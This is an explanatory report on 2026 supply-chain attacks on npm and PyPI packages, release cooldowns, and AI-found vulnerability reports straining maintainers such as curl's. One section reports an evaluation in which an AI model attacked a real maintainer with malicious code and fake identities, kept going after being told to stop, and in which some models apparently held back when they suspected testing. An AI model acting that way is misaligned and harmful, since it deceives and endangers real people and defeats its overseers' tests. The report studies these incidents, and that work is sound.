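An attacker who steals a maintainer's publishing credentials can release malware the same day under a name that users already trust, whereas Jia Tan worked on xz for more than two years before publishing a version with a backdoor. Several hijacked releases in 2026 stayed public for less than two hours, and one still infected the computers of two OpenAI employees.

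### How attackers hijack a release

Many projects publish through a *release pipeline*, an automated system that tests the code, builds the package and uploads it to a registry such as npm or its Python counterpart, PyPI. The pipeline needs permission to upload, often in the form of a secret token. It also runs tools written by other people, such as security scanners, and a malicious tool may be able to read the token.

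An attacker with a stolen token can upload a malicious package directly, bypassing the release pipeline, or alter the pipeline so that it builds and publishes the malware like a normal release. Attackers used a direct upload against LiteLLM in March 2026 and altered its pipeline in October.

Jia Tan's backdoor had to stay hidden because it was meant to let one person into servers later. The malware in the 2026 packages copied passwords and keys from each machine and sent them to the attackers, so it could succeed even if the registry removed the package the same morning. Even after removal, anyone who installed the package has to replace every credential the malware could have read.

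### Malware that publishes itself

Some stolen credentials are tokens for publishing other packages. Malware that uses them to spread without further help from its authors is a *worm*. Shai-Hulud, the self-replicating npm attack of September 2025, belongs to this type, and so does the attack of May 2026 on TanStack, a family of JavaScript packages for building web applications. Runtime Verification's *What the TanStack npm compromise tells us about software trust* (2026) describes how the later one spread:

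1. A developer installs an infected package.
2. The malware copies credentials from the developer's machine, including any npm tokens.
3. If the developer maintains packages too, the malware uses the tokens to publish infected versions of them.
4. Other developers install those versions, and the cycle starts again.

A worm can spread faster than people can investigate each package by hand. If every infected maintainer led to two more within an hour, a single infection would cause 1,024 new ones in the tenth hour. Real worms don't spread so evenly, because many victims maintain no packages and registries intervene. But a project can still start spreading malware before its maintainers have heard of the attack.

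In 2026, attackers also hijacked Axios, a widely used JavaScript library for sending web requests. After that, OpenAI sped up its work on several defences, including a *release cooldown*, which blocks new package versions until they have been public for a set time. OpenAI had not finished this work when the TanStack attack happened.

### TanStack and OpenAI

On 11 May 2026, attackers published malicious versions of 42 TanStack packages. Developers who installed one during a window of about six minutes received malware that collected cloud keys, npm credentials and the keys they used to log in to GitHub and servers.

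Two days later, OpenAI confirmed it was among the victims. OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) is the clearest public account of a hijacked package reaching a frontier lab. The malware ran on two employees' devices in the corporate network. From there, the attackers got into some of the internal code repositories these employees could use and took what OpenAI called "limited credential material". OpenAI found no evidence that the attackers had reached customer data, production systems or its intellectual property, or had altered its software.

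OpenAI isolated the devices, ended the affected users' sessions and replaced all credentials in the affected repositories. It also temporarily restricted the deployment of new code and hired an outside forensics firm. These are OpenAI's own findings, published very soon after the attack, but the company did disclose the awkward fact that the repositories had contained the signing certificates for its apps on Windows, macOS, iOS and Android.

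A signing certificate lets a computer confirm who made an app. A criminal with OpenAI's certificates might have been able to pass off a fake ChatGPT app as genuine. OpenAI found no sign that anyone had done so, but decided to replace the certificates and sign all its apps again.

OpenAI scheduled the revocation of its old macOS certificate for 12 June, 30 days after its statement, to give people time to update. Once the certificate was revoked, Macs would block new downloads and first launches of apps signed with it. In the meantime, OpenAI arranged for Apple's approval process, called notarization, to reject any new app signed with the old certificate. A fake app would therefore lack approval, and macOS would block it unless the user deliberately overrode the warning.

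OpenAI could prepare corrected apps quickly, but like an upstream maintainer, it now depended on its users to install them.

OpenAI was introducing a release cooldown, a setting called minimumReleaseAge, in phases, and the two infected devices did not have it yet. The company wrote that the updated configuration would have prevented the download. This is easy to believe, because even a one-hour cooldown would have outlasted a six-minute window.

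### Why signed provenance did not help

*Provenance* is a signed record of where a package came from, including the repository and the automated build that produced it. A user's tools can check this record before installation. If an attacker uses a stolen token to upload a package from their own computer, the record will be missing or will show the wrong source.

The TanStack attackers exploited a mistake in the project's pipeline configuration, and the pipeline then published their malware under TanStack's identity. The signatures were valid and the provenance was accurate because the packages really had come from that pipeline. But provenance doesn't establish that a maintainer approved the code or that the code is safe.

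Runtime Verification argues that much of the software world assumes a package from the real publisher does what the publisher claims. The company works on proving programs correct, so it has an interest in this argument, but TanStack is a good example of it.

Provenance might have been more useful against the xz backdoor. A rule that every release must come from an automated build of the public repository would have forced Jia Tan to put the trigger where other people could see it, though they might still have missed it.

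### LiteLLM in March 2026

LiteLLM gives programs a single way to call more than 100 language models. It is attractive to thieves because the machines that run it often hold cloud credentials and keys to several companies' AI services.

The March attack began with Trivy, an open-source tool that scans software for known flaws. *When security scanners become the weapon*, an account by the security company Integrity360, traces the attack to late February, when an autonomous AI bot stole a GitHub token from Trivy's repository. On 19 March a criminal group called TeamPCP used access that remained from that break-in to distribute a malicious version of Trivy. LiteLLM's pipeline did not pin Trivy to a known version, so it ran the malicious one, which stole LiteLLM's token for publishing on PyPI.

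LiteLLM was more cautious about the cause, writing only that it believed the compromise came through Trivy. On the day of the attack, Coopersmith (2026) told a public security mailing list in *litellm pypi packages compromised, infostealer added* that the attackers appeared to have used Trivy to reach other packages.

The attackers uploaded LiteLLM 1.82.7 to PyPI at 10:39 UTC on 24 March and 1.82.8 soon afterwards. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), PyPI blocked both after about 40 minutes, but the notice's warning covered anyone who had installed LiteLLM up to 16:00 that day. The longer window was presumably a precaution, since LiteLLM's *Security townhall updates* (2026) gives 16:00 as the time by which the packages had been deleted.

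The attackers had bypassed the official pipeline and had not changed the public repository, so people who installed LiteLLM from its source code were safe. Users of its official Docker image, a ready-to-run bundle of the program and everything it needs, were also safe because the image pinned its dependencies to exact versions and did not use the malicious packages. A provenance check could also have caught the malicious packages if LiteLLM's genuine releases carried provenance from the pipeline.

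Some victims never chose to install LiteLLM. An AI agent framework, for example, could pull in the hijacked release as a transitive dependency if nothing in the chain pinned LiteLLM's version.

LiteLLM replaced its maintainers' credentials and checked earlier releases by comparing the published packages with the repository. On 30 March the company announced a clean version built by a new pipeline with isolated environments and stronger checks. It also began signing its Docker images.

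### LiteLLM in October 2026

The second attack bypassed these improvements with an old key. On 27 May, a configuration file in one of LiteLLM's public repositories exposed the master key to an experimental system for running AI agents. Wang (2026), in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, reports that the company soon noticed, removed the file and listed the exposed keys for cancellation. However, nobody cancelled the master key, and an attacker used it on 10 October, 136 days after the leak.

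The agent system needed a GitHub token so its agents could propose code changes. LiteLLM had given it an unrestricted token belonging to the owner of the company's GitHub organization. The attacker took this token, gained control of every repository, and then stole two engineers' tokens.

LiteLLM normally required an engineer to start each release and a special account on a physical device in its office to approve it. That week, the company had relaxed the rule to publish fixes more often, so any two engineers could start and approve a release, and the attacker had tokens for two. Wang notes that the attacker could have used the owner's token to switch off the rule anyway, though that would have attracted more attention.

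Most of the times below come from The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026).

| Time on 21 October (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:08 to 11:08 | The attacker overrides protections and points the pipeline at a lookalike repository |
| 11:39 | The pipeline publishes LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI |
| 11:46 | The pipeline publishes the Docker images |
| 12:06 | A researcher at the security company Upwind reports the attack |
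| Shortly before 13:00 | LiteLLM's staff become aware of it |
| 13:23 | PyPI blocks the package |
| 14:20 | LiteLLM finishes removing the malicious Docker images |

An outsider reported the malware within 27 minutes, but it stayed on PyPI for another 77 minutes. It was early morning in California, and LiteLLM had to wake the people who could remove the Docker images.

Because LiteLLM's real pipeline had built and signed the release, a valid signature offered no protection. The official Docker image, which had kept its users safe in March, could now infect them. Users who had pinned an older version of LiteLLM were still protected. Comparing the new package with the official repository before installing it also protected users, since the malicious code did not come from the repository, but few users have time to do that for every update.

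According to Microsoft's analysis, the malware ran whenever Python started on an infected machine, even for programs that never used LiteLLM. *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) reports about 49,000 downloads, citing the cloud security company Wiz. The number of victims is probably smaller, because automated systems often download the same package repeatedly.

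Within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon cloud credentials to see which AI models the accounts could use. Criminals use such accounts to run expensive models at the victims' cost. A company that heard about the attack the next morning and replaced its keys at once would have been too late to prevent these tests.

### Which AI companies were affected

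OpenAI is the only frontier lab confirmed as a victim in these accounts, and its case involved TanStack. The evidence about LiteLLM users is less specific.

In August 2026, the security companies CloudSEK and Hudson Rock reported that the March attackers had obtained credentials from more than 2,500 organizations. TechRadar's *Massive supply-chain attack sees terabytes of data* names Amazon Web Services, Cisco, Samsung, Salesforce and several others, but no frontier AI lab. The list is partial, so a lab's absence from it is weak evidence that the lab's credentials were not taken.

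CloudSEK also counted 434,000 affected automated pipelines. That seems high for packages that were public for about 40 minutes, and some of the data may have come from TeamPCP's other attacks that month. Integrity360, for instance, describes a self-spreading worm that the group released between 20 and 23 March. But many companies rebuild their software automatically throughout the day, so their pipelines could have downloaded the packages in those 40 minutes without anyone starting a build.

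Some of the credentials still worked almost five months later, thousands of times longer than the package was available. The researcher Kevin Beaumont tested some of them and found valid keys belonging to an organization that claimed to have replaced them.

When Martin reported on the October release five days after it happened, no organization had publicly confirmed a breach from it. Australian police have charged two men they accuse of belonging to TeamPCP, which investigators link to the March attack. The October attacker has not been identified.

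A lab that never installs LiteLLM can still be affected through its customers. Keys stolen from those customers give criminals access to the lab's models, and the lab then has to distinguish the criminals from the paying users.

### What a release cooldown can stop

A cooldown works if somebody discovers the malware before the waiting period ends. It would have easily stopped the recent hijackings, but the older attacks would have been harder to stop this way.

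| Malicious release | Time until removal or public warning | Blocked by a seven-day cooldown? |
|---|---|---|
| TanStack, May 2026 | About 6 minutes | Yes |
| LiteLLM, March 2026 | About 40 minutes | Yes |
| LiteLLM on PyPI, October 2026 | 1 hour 44 minutes | Yes |
| xz 5.6.0, 2024 | 34 days | No |
| flatmap-stream, used by event-stream, 2018 | 52 days | No |

Someone who waited seven days before installing xz 5.6.0 could have installed it on 2 March 2024, 27 days before Freund's warning. A longer cooldown would have helped only because Freund was already running the new version. If everyone, including Freund, had waited 40 days, he would not have noticed his slow logins in time.

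This objection is weaker for ordinary credential-stealing malware, because security companies can inspect new packages without using them in their own products. Attackers could respond by making the malware lie dormant for a week, but the suspicious code would be available for inspection all that time. The table is also biased towards attacks discovered quickly, since nobody can list the ones still hidden.

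A cooldown also delays fixes. A company with a seven-day cooldown and no exemption could not have installed the first Log4Shell fix until 17 December 2021, after attacks had become widespread.

But the rule doesn't add seven days to every update. If a user would have installed a fix *t* days after its release, a cooldown of *c* days causes an extra delay of

*max(0, c − t)*

A seven-day cooldown adds six days for a team that normally updates within a day and none for a team that takes ten. Even projects with Dependabot's automatic version updates typically took longer than a week to adopt a fix, so the cooldown would not have delayed most of those updates. It would mainly delay the fastest users, who probably include well-staffed AI labs.

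Delays can also accumulate along a chain of dependencies. Suppose a library's maintainers fix a flaw, a second package bundles the library, a third bundles the second, and a lab uses the third. If the lab and the maintainers of both packages each update exactly seven days after a new release, the fix takes 21 days to reach the lab. The lab can waive its own seven-day wait but not the other 14 days.

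In a rough comparison of the options, a hypothetical lab that installs everything on the day of release would encounter one hijacked release and ten urgent security fixes in a year. The registry would remove the hijacked release within two hours.

| Policy | Hijacked release | Total extra delay for ten urgent fixes |
|---|---|---|
| No cooldown | Installed, if an update runs during those two hours | 0 days |
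| One-day cooldown | Blocked | 10 days |
| Seven-day cooldown | Blocked | 70 days |
| Seven-day cooldown, with urgent fixes let through after a one-day check | Blocked | 10 days |

The 70 days are worse than they look, because attackers are most likely to exploit an urgent flaw just after its publication. But a single hijacked release can expose every credential on a machine. A one-day cooldown would have blocked all three of the 2026 releases in the earlier table. The remaining six days of a seven-day cooldown protect against hijacks that take longer to discover, but they are worth having only if the exemption for urgent fixes works.

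A tool that exempts only releases with a published security advisory would miss many security fixes, since maintainers often make them without publicly mentioning security. A lab also can't trust a release just because its publisher labels it urgent, because a hijacker can use the same label. Someone has to read the change, or at least confirm through a separate channel that the maintainers made it. When attackers are already using a flaw, as they were in the PHP emergency of October 2026, the lab may have only hours to do this.

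A cooldown also works only in the tools that enforce it. A cooldown on JavaScript packages would not have kept a malicious copy of Trivy out of LiteLLM's pipeline or delayed a Docker image. xz reached most of its users through Linux distributions, which have their own update systems.

### An AI model pressures a maintainer

The hijackers stole authority that others had earned. In July 2026, an AI model instead tried to persuade a real maintainer to accept malicious code, during a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models.

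AISI had asked Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, a common form of cybersecurity exercise. The model wrongly connected an unrelated open-source project with the exercise, submitted malicious code to the project and used fake identities to press its maintainer to accept the code. The maintainer refused. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) found no resulting harm.

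AISI had given the models internet access and switched off the developers' cybersecurity safeguards to measure what the models could do. It ran the exercise 122 times with seven models. Across ten of those runs, models took 19 unauthorized actions against real people or organizations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

Nine in 43 is about 21%, but this should not be treated as the model's general rate. The runs were not independent, because in some of them models found and used accounts and instructions that a model in an earlier run had left online. Constantin (2026) explains in *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* that a mistake in the instructions had also ruled out the intended solution in some cases. This made the task very hard or impossible within the rules. But AISI saw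 similar behaviour in runs with correct instructions.

The activity began on 25 July, and AISI detected it on the 28th through its general security monitoring. Staff stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert. AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests and resumed most of its evaluations around the start of October, after adding tighter internet controls and live monitoring. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes these changes.

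Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, found the attacks "entirely unsurprising" given the open internet access and missing safeguards. AISI acknowledged that its choices had partly enabled them. A week before AISI's disclosure, Anthropic reported that one of its models had uploaded malware to PyPI in another test, according to The Record's *Anthropic AI agent faked identities, phished real developers*.

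### The October follow-up

On 23 October, AISI and Anthropic published separate investigations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms the count of nine runs and the test conditions. AISI's *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examines whether the model attacked because it mistook the maintainer for part of the simulation. The researchers replayed the incident without internet access and gave the model increasingly clear evidence that the maintainer was a real, unrelated person.

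Mythos 5 continued the attack in every replay the researchers observed, even with 16 such additions to its notes. When asked separately, it often answered that the attack would harm a real person. When the researchers explicitly instructed it not to attack, it still attacked in three of 25 replays. They think the model's reasoning favoured whatever conclusion let it continue the task, but caution that their evidence about the cause is indirect.

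They also put eight models through 100 simulated scenarios and counted how often each tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise.

| Model | Share of runs with an attempted delivery |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% |

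The low rates for the newer Claude models are encouraging but hard to interpret, because these models suspected they were being tested much more often than Mythos 5 did and may have held back because of it. GPT-6 Astra's rate may be misleading in the opposite direction. In 89% of its runs, it stated in its reasoning that the results it was receiving were fabricated, so it might act differently against a project it believed was real.

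The models' reasons for stopping also differed. GPT-6 Astra and most of the newer Claude models mainly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or outside the task. Mythos 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 mostly cited practical obstacles, which suggests they would attack more often if attacking were easier.

### Cheaper pressure on maintainers

The pressure on Lasse Collin to share control of xz built up over months, while Mythos 5 created its false identities and applied its pressure within a single run, with nobody directing it. AISI ran the model with internet access and no safeguards, and an attacker would choose much the same conditions if they could get a capable model without safeguards.

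Low cost matters even if most attempts fail. Suppose that maintainers refuse 99% of such approaches. An attacker who tries 100 projects then has a chance of

*1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63%*

of getting malicious code into at least one. The 99% is invented, and the attempts would not be truly independent, since a warning from one maintainer can alert the others. But the attacker can afford many failures, whereas each maintainer has to spend time judging every approach.

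Mythos 5 did not show that an AI can repeat what Jia Tan achieved. It asked a stranger to accept suspicious code almost at once, and both the maintainer and a member of the public saw through it. Gaining the right to publish releases would take a long record of good contributions. But if models can help build that record, as Przymus and Durieux expected, an attacker would need far less than two years of a person's work. Project rules that make newcomers wait for publishing rights would still slow the attack down, but they would no longer make it laborious.

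## AI finds flaws faster than maintainers can fix them, 2026

Honest strangers also take up maintainers' time, and many more of them got in touch in 2026. As CNCF warned maintainers, AI models now let people with little expertise find real flaws in open-source code. The models can also write convincing reports of flaws that don't exist, which maintainers still have to read.

The developers of curl have documented this change in unusual detail. Programs use curl to transfer data over the internet, either as a command or through its library, libcurl. Daniel Stenberg, who founded and still leads the project, estimates that about 30 billion copies are in use, in phones, cars, televisions and servers.

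### How curl's reports improved

Until early 2026, people who found a flaw in curl could claim a reward, known as a bug bounty. Some reported flaws that an AI model had made up. Stenberg's slides *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026) describe one report in which the faulty function did not exist, the crash never happened and the debugging output was invented. Developers call such reports "AI slop". In one week of December 2025, the curl project received twelve reports through HackerOne, a site that handles security reports, and confirmed none, according to Stenberg's weekly email of 20 December 2025.

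AI tools were already useful to skilled users. By mid-October 2025, curl's developers had finished checking 809 possible problems reported by two specialized tools, ZeroPath and Aisle. About 15% were real, and the developers had fixed them all, according to Stenberg's weekly email of 17 October.

On 1 February 2026, curl ended its bounty and stopped using HackerOne. Reports became less frequent at first, though Stenberg's weekly email of 12 February mentions that some slop still arrived. The project went back to HackerOne in March, without the rewards, because GitHub's reporting system lacked features the team needed. From then on, reports were more frequent and much better. Stenberg's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) puts the share of confirmed security flaws at 15% to 16%, about the level of 2024, before the slop. Roughly another 43% of the year's reports described ordinary bugs wrongly reported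 as security flaws, so more than half of all reports identified something worth fixing.

Ending the rewards may have deterred some people who sent slop, but better AI models are the more likely reason for the good reports. When Stenberg asked other developers about their experience, people from 27 other projects, including Firefox, Python and the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system), described the same trend. He called the poll unscientific, and it did not measure how many reports the kernel's security team receives. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) gives some idea of what the kernel's developers may face. An OpenAI model searched the kernel's more than 30 million lines of code and flagged hundreds of possible flaws. For 24 of them, it also produced a working attack that gives an ordinary user extra privileges.

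### A record year

In September 2025, curl was receiving three or four reports a week. On 14 May 2026 it received 18 within 24 hours. Stenberg compared this to two months' worth of reports two years earlier in his weekly email of 18 May 2026. By late May the average was more than one a day, four to five times the 2024 rate, according to Stenberg's *The pressure* (2026).

The number of confirmed flaws also kept exceeding Stenberg's forecasts. In April he thought curl might publish close to 50 in 2026, and in May he raised his estimate to at least 60. By November the project had confirmed 81, as he reports in *curl on OSS-Scanner*.

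Most of the flaws were minor. In May, Stenberg wrote that curl had still not published a high-severity flaw since October 2023. Then, on 15 September, Luna Tong of Anthropic reported a high-severity flaw that the company had found with OSS Scanner, its new service that searches open-source projects for flaws. If a server interrupted an upload in a particular way, curl went on using memory it had already released. A malicious server could in theory exploit this to run its own code on the uploading machine, though Stenberg thought a crash far more likely.

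The team confirmed the flaw within hours and cut its release cycle from eight weeks to six. The fix came out on 14 October with fixes for 21 less serious flaws. Anthropic therefore knew about a serious flaw in one of the world's most widely used libraries at least 29 days before the public could install the official fix, just as Google had known about Heartbleed before its fix was released.

curl's developers also reduced their workload by turning reports away. They accepted no security reports from 1 July to 3 August 2026, except from customers with a paid support contract. A lab without a contract that found a serious flaw in early July could have waited almost five weeks just to report it. Stenberg (2026) called the break possibly the project's best decision in a long while, because the maintainers rested and returned to work they enjoyed. He knew of no harm to users, but admitted that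 it was too early to tell whether attackers had benefited.

Since 26 October, curl has asked people to report low- and medium-severity flaws in its public issue tracker, where anyone can help assess and fix them. Stenberg accepts that attackers can also read the tracker and will have slightly longer to exploit these flaws. The project merges each fix as soon as it works but publishes the CVE only with the next release, perhaps several weeks later. A lab can therefore patch its own copy of curl sooner by following the tracker than by waiting for CVE alerts.

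### What a maintainer does with one report

Stenberg's *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (2025) describes step by step how the curl project handles a private report. Most of the times below come from that account, which predates the flood of 2026.

| Step | Work | Time |
|---|---|---|
| First reply | One of the seven members of the security team answers | Within an hour on average |
| Assessment | Several members test the claim, question the reporter and decide how serious the problem is | Hours to several days |
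| Fix | A developer writes and tests a correction | Usually short, once the team has confirmed the flaw |
| Advisory | The team works out which versions are affected and which change introduced the flaw, then writes it up | Varies |
| Early notice | The team sends the fix privately to Linux distributions | About a week before release |
| Release | curl publishes the new version and the CVE on the same day | Up to 56 days until the next regular release |

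Assessing reports takes up much of the maintainers' time, and good reports take longer to assess than bad ones. A developer can almost immediately reject a report about a function that doesn't exist. An accurate report may describe a sequence of unusual settings that makes curl misbehave, and the team must then decide whether any real program would use curl that way. Stenberg finds that AI models are still poor at telling a bug from a security flaw, although human reporters have trouble with this too.

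AI-written reports also run to hundreds of lines and are often repetitive. Several people may run the same tool and report the same flaw. But the reports now often include a *reproducer*, a small program that triggers the flaw, which used to be one of the hardest things for a reporter to provide. CNCF warns that some reproducers are worthless. A model may copy code out of the project and attack the copy, which doesn't show that anyone could attack the real program.

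The curl team can't just ignore minor flaws, because if it refuses a CVE for a real flaw, the reporter can appeal to MITRE, which settles such disputes. One reporter did so in February 2026 over a bug with web addresses that begin with a dot. MITRE asked the team three times to explain its decision before agreeing with it in June, more than six months after curl had fixed the bug. But publishing CVEs too readily creates work for security teams all over the world, who then have to check and update their copies of curl.

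Searching for flaws now costs far less than reviewing the results. In his slides, Stenberg quotes an example from Contrast Security, which sells security software. An AI scan of a business application with 1.8 million lines of code cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. At half an hour per finding, an engineer's time to review them would cost about $128,000, some 400 times as much as the scan, not including any fixes.

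Larger projects may get stuck at a later step. Kubernetes has a more developed process for sorting reports than most projects, but according to CNCF it was starting to fall behind on writing and releasing fixes.

### Anthropic's Project Glasswing

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing in April 2026, giving selected companies early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws. The aim was to let them repair their software before attackers had a similar model. Anthropic also used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. *Project Glasswing* (2026) mentions that much of Anthropic's own infrastructure relies on these projects.

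| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Reported, but not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

In the 164 days between these counts, Anthropic's total grew by about 21 reports a day, while maintainers patched just over three a day. The number of new reports was probably higher, because the November count leaves out duplicates that earlier counts included.

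Anthropic's explanation in May for the low share of patches, that the reports were recent, is weaker now because every report in the May total was at least 164 days old by 2 November. Even if all 629 patches had gone to those 1,596 reports, only 39% would have had a patch, well after a 90-day deadline. The real share must be lower, unless Anthropic has since discarded many of the early reports as duplicates or missed many patches.

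Some unpatched reports don't describe a danger, because they are mistaken or concern real bugs that the maintainers see no need to fix. Anthropic also misses some patches, because maintainers don't always announce them and the company has to look for them with its own models.

### What Anthropic chose to report

Anthropic sends some of its findings to six outside security firms, whose staff reproduce each problem, judge how serious it is and write a report for the maintainers. It sends others straight to the maintainers, in some cases because they asked for the raw findings.

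By November the firms had reviewed 6,376 findings and judged 6,009 (94.2%) valid. This rate doesn't apply to all 37,966 possible flaws, since Anthropic gave priority to those that looked most serious. It also doesn't describe most of the reports maintainers received, because 3,225 of the 5,087 had gone to them directly. Anthropic warns that these may contain false alarms.

The firms agreed less often with the model's severity ratings. In May, Anthropic published results for 1,752 findings that the model had rated high or critical. The reviewers judged 1,587 of them valid, but confirmed the high or critical rating for only 1,094. A maintainer who relied on the model's unreviewed ratings would have treated many lesser problems as urgent.

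Anthropic had more confirmed flaws than it could report, and in May it had yet to report 827 that it considered high or critical severity. Some maintainers had asked the company to slow down because they needed more time to design patches. Anthropic put the average time to patch a high- or critical-severity flaw at two weeks, but as of May maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 it had reported. The average probably covers only finished patches, which would leave out the flaws that were taking longest.

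Companies that owned the code moved much faster. Anthropic's business customers used one of its publicly available models to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Mozilla fixed 271 in one version of Firefox after trying Mythos Preview. Anthropic says businesses were faster because they were repairing their own code, whereas open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers and coordinated disclosure. The comparison supports this explanation, although businesses can also choose to fix their easiest flaws first.

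### Doubts about Anthropic's figures

In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) objected that maintainers had patched almost none of the flaws and wrote that there was "something fishy about the data". He also criticized Anthropic for withholding details and expecting people to trust it. Anthropic's May post, which he was discussing, had already given three reasons for the low number of patches: many reports were recent, Anthropic was probably missing some fixes, and maintainers were overloaded. Accounts from Stenberg and CNCF make the last reason credible.

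The complaint about secrecy is harder to answer, because publishing the details of an unpatched flaw would help attackers. Anthropic's partial solution is a public ledger of *hashes*, which are short codes calculated from documents. Even a tiny change to a document produces a different code. Anthropic publishes the hash of each finding first and the finding itself when the disclosure period ends. Anyone can then check that the company has not rewritten the finding. Outsiders still have to wait for the details to judge whether the flaw is real.

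Nearly three weeks after the ledger launched, VulnCheck could find only 27 fixed flaws in it, although Anthropic had announced 88 published advisories. Five months into the project, the ledger listed 202 fixed flaws in 113 projects, but Anthropic had withdrawn even more entries or marked them as duplicates. VulnCheck therefore doubted Anthropic's figure at the time, which was that 91.4% of findings were valid.

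Part of the disagreement is about definitions. Anthropic counts a finding as valid if the bug is real, even if somebody had already reported it or the maintainer doesn't intend to fix it. The share of valid findings can therefore be high even if many are duplicates. In November, Anthropic lowered three of its totals after it found that many of its reports repeated one another. This supports VulnCheck's suspicion that the earlier totals were too high, but it doesn't show that the findings were false.

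curl's experience shows how much the definition matters. On 5 November, Anthropic's OSS Scanner sent the project 45 supposed security flaws at once. Stenberg spread them over several days to soften the effect on his colleagues. The team confirmed five as security flaws and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. Another three were not bugs at all, and the last was wrong in a worse way, since the suggested change would have created the very flaw it warned about.

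By curl's standard, 11% of these findings were correct, but 91% pointed to a real problem. Anthropic's definition falls between these two standards, because it accepts some bugs that a maintainer would not treat as a security issue. curl had just tightened its standard, so the 11% is lower than it would have been earlier in the year. An earlier scan with Mythos gave a similar result on a smaller scale, with the team accepting one of the five flaws it listed as "confirmed".

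### Fewer reports with more preparation

OpenAI started Patch the Planet in June 2026 with Trail of Bits, a security company. Its engineers first ask a project's maintainers what help they want. The engineers then search for flaws with OpenAI's models, check each finding by hand, remove duplicates and write patches in the form the maintainers prefer. The maintainers still decide what to accept. The first participants included curl, Python and the Go programming language.

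Trail of Bits' running count of the results lists 2,036 reports on 70 projects. The maintainers have merged fixes for 466 and are considering another 213. Trail of Bits labels the remaining 1,357 "reported + confirmed". More than two dozen of the reports concern vLLM, the inference server that Mistral uses. In several, a user could fill the server's memory by sending a small image with unusual settings. Another, rated high, describes a new way to get a forged message to code that loads pickles. A lab that runs vLLM can use this list to check its own servers.

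GitHub and its owner Microsoft have been more selective. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot in which the companies reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked, private reports for six projects.

The programmes' shares of flaws fixed are hard to compare. Trail of Bits counts 23% of reports as fixed, and Anthropic counts 12%. Trail of Bits' total includes reports closed during triage, and Anthropic's share would fall below 2% if its total included every possible flaw its models found. Trail of Bits also counts merged fixes, while Anthropic's main page counts released ones. Patch the Planet works with projects that agreed in advance and usually supplies the patch, while Anthropic contacted many more projects, including some that had not asked for help.

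A fairer test would randomly assign similar projects to the two approaches and compare how many serious flaws their maintainers had fixed after six months, but nobody appears to have run one. Writing the patch and agreeing on the work first spares maintainers some of the tasks they find hardest to fit in, so it probably makes some difference.

### When the labs publish

The two labs also differ over deadlines. OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) sets no fixed date for publishing a flaw. OpenAI normally waits for the maintainer's consent, but may publish without it if attackers are already using the flaw, or if the maintainer doesn't respond or seems unlikely to act. Before OpenAI reports a flaw found by an automated system, a security engineer has to review it. If an engineer found the flaw, a second engineer reviews it.

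Anthropic's fixed deadlines put more pressure on maintainers and give users a date by which they will learn of the danger. OpenAI's policy is easier on an overloaded project, but users could remain unaware of a flaw for as long as the maintainer takes to fix it. Anthropic plans to shorten its deadlines in January 2027, when many of its earlier reports may still be waiting for a patch. The shorter deadlines apply only to new reports, but the same maintainers will have to deal with both the old and new ones.

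Under OpenAI's policy, when the lab reports a flaw, a member of its disclosure team also checks whether OpenAI uses the affected software and, if so, alerts the engineers responsible. Anthropic has promised to scan every open-source package it adopts in future.

### The people who do the work

Figures on how AI has affected open-source maintainers as a whole are hard to collect because each project runs itself (Zorz, 2026, *AI is adding to the review load on open-source projects*, reporting on a paper by six computer scientists and security specialists). Surveys from before the surge in AI-found flaws are of limited help. *A Mixed-Methods Study of Open-Source Software Maintainers* (2024) found that maintainers struggled most with a lack of trust in the software supply chain and too little automation for handling flaws. Some ignored security reports altogether, even though their projects had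 had flaws before.

There is no reliable current figure for how many maintainers are paid or close to burnout, so the best evidence comes from individuals. Stenberg has worked on curl full-time since 2019, typically 50 hours a week plus late evenings. In May 2026 he wrote that his wife had raised concerns about his hours for the first time, and that he might have to reduce them. By October he described all of curl's key maintainers as overloaded. He is better placed than many maintainers because customers pay for his work and he has six experienced colleagues on the security team.

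Funding is also very uneven. According to Zorz, the Linux Foundation's income in 2024 was $292 million, while the Apache Software Foundation, whose volunteers maintain Log4j, took in $2.4 million. Neither figure measures what maintainers earn. AI companies have pledged money to help maintainers, but curl's experience suggests that users rarely pay unless they have to. During the July break, only paying customers could get help with a security problem, and no company signed a new contract.

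### An invented backlog

A maintainer who falls only slightly behind each week can soon be unable to meet a deadline. Suppose that a project receives ten valid reports a week and can fix six. It starts with no backlog and deals with reports in the order in which they arrive. The backlog then grows by four a week, and a report that arrives after *n* weeks has to wait about

*(4n / 6) × 7 ≈ 4.7n days*

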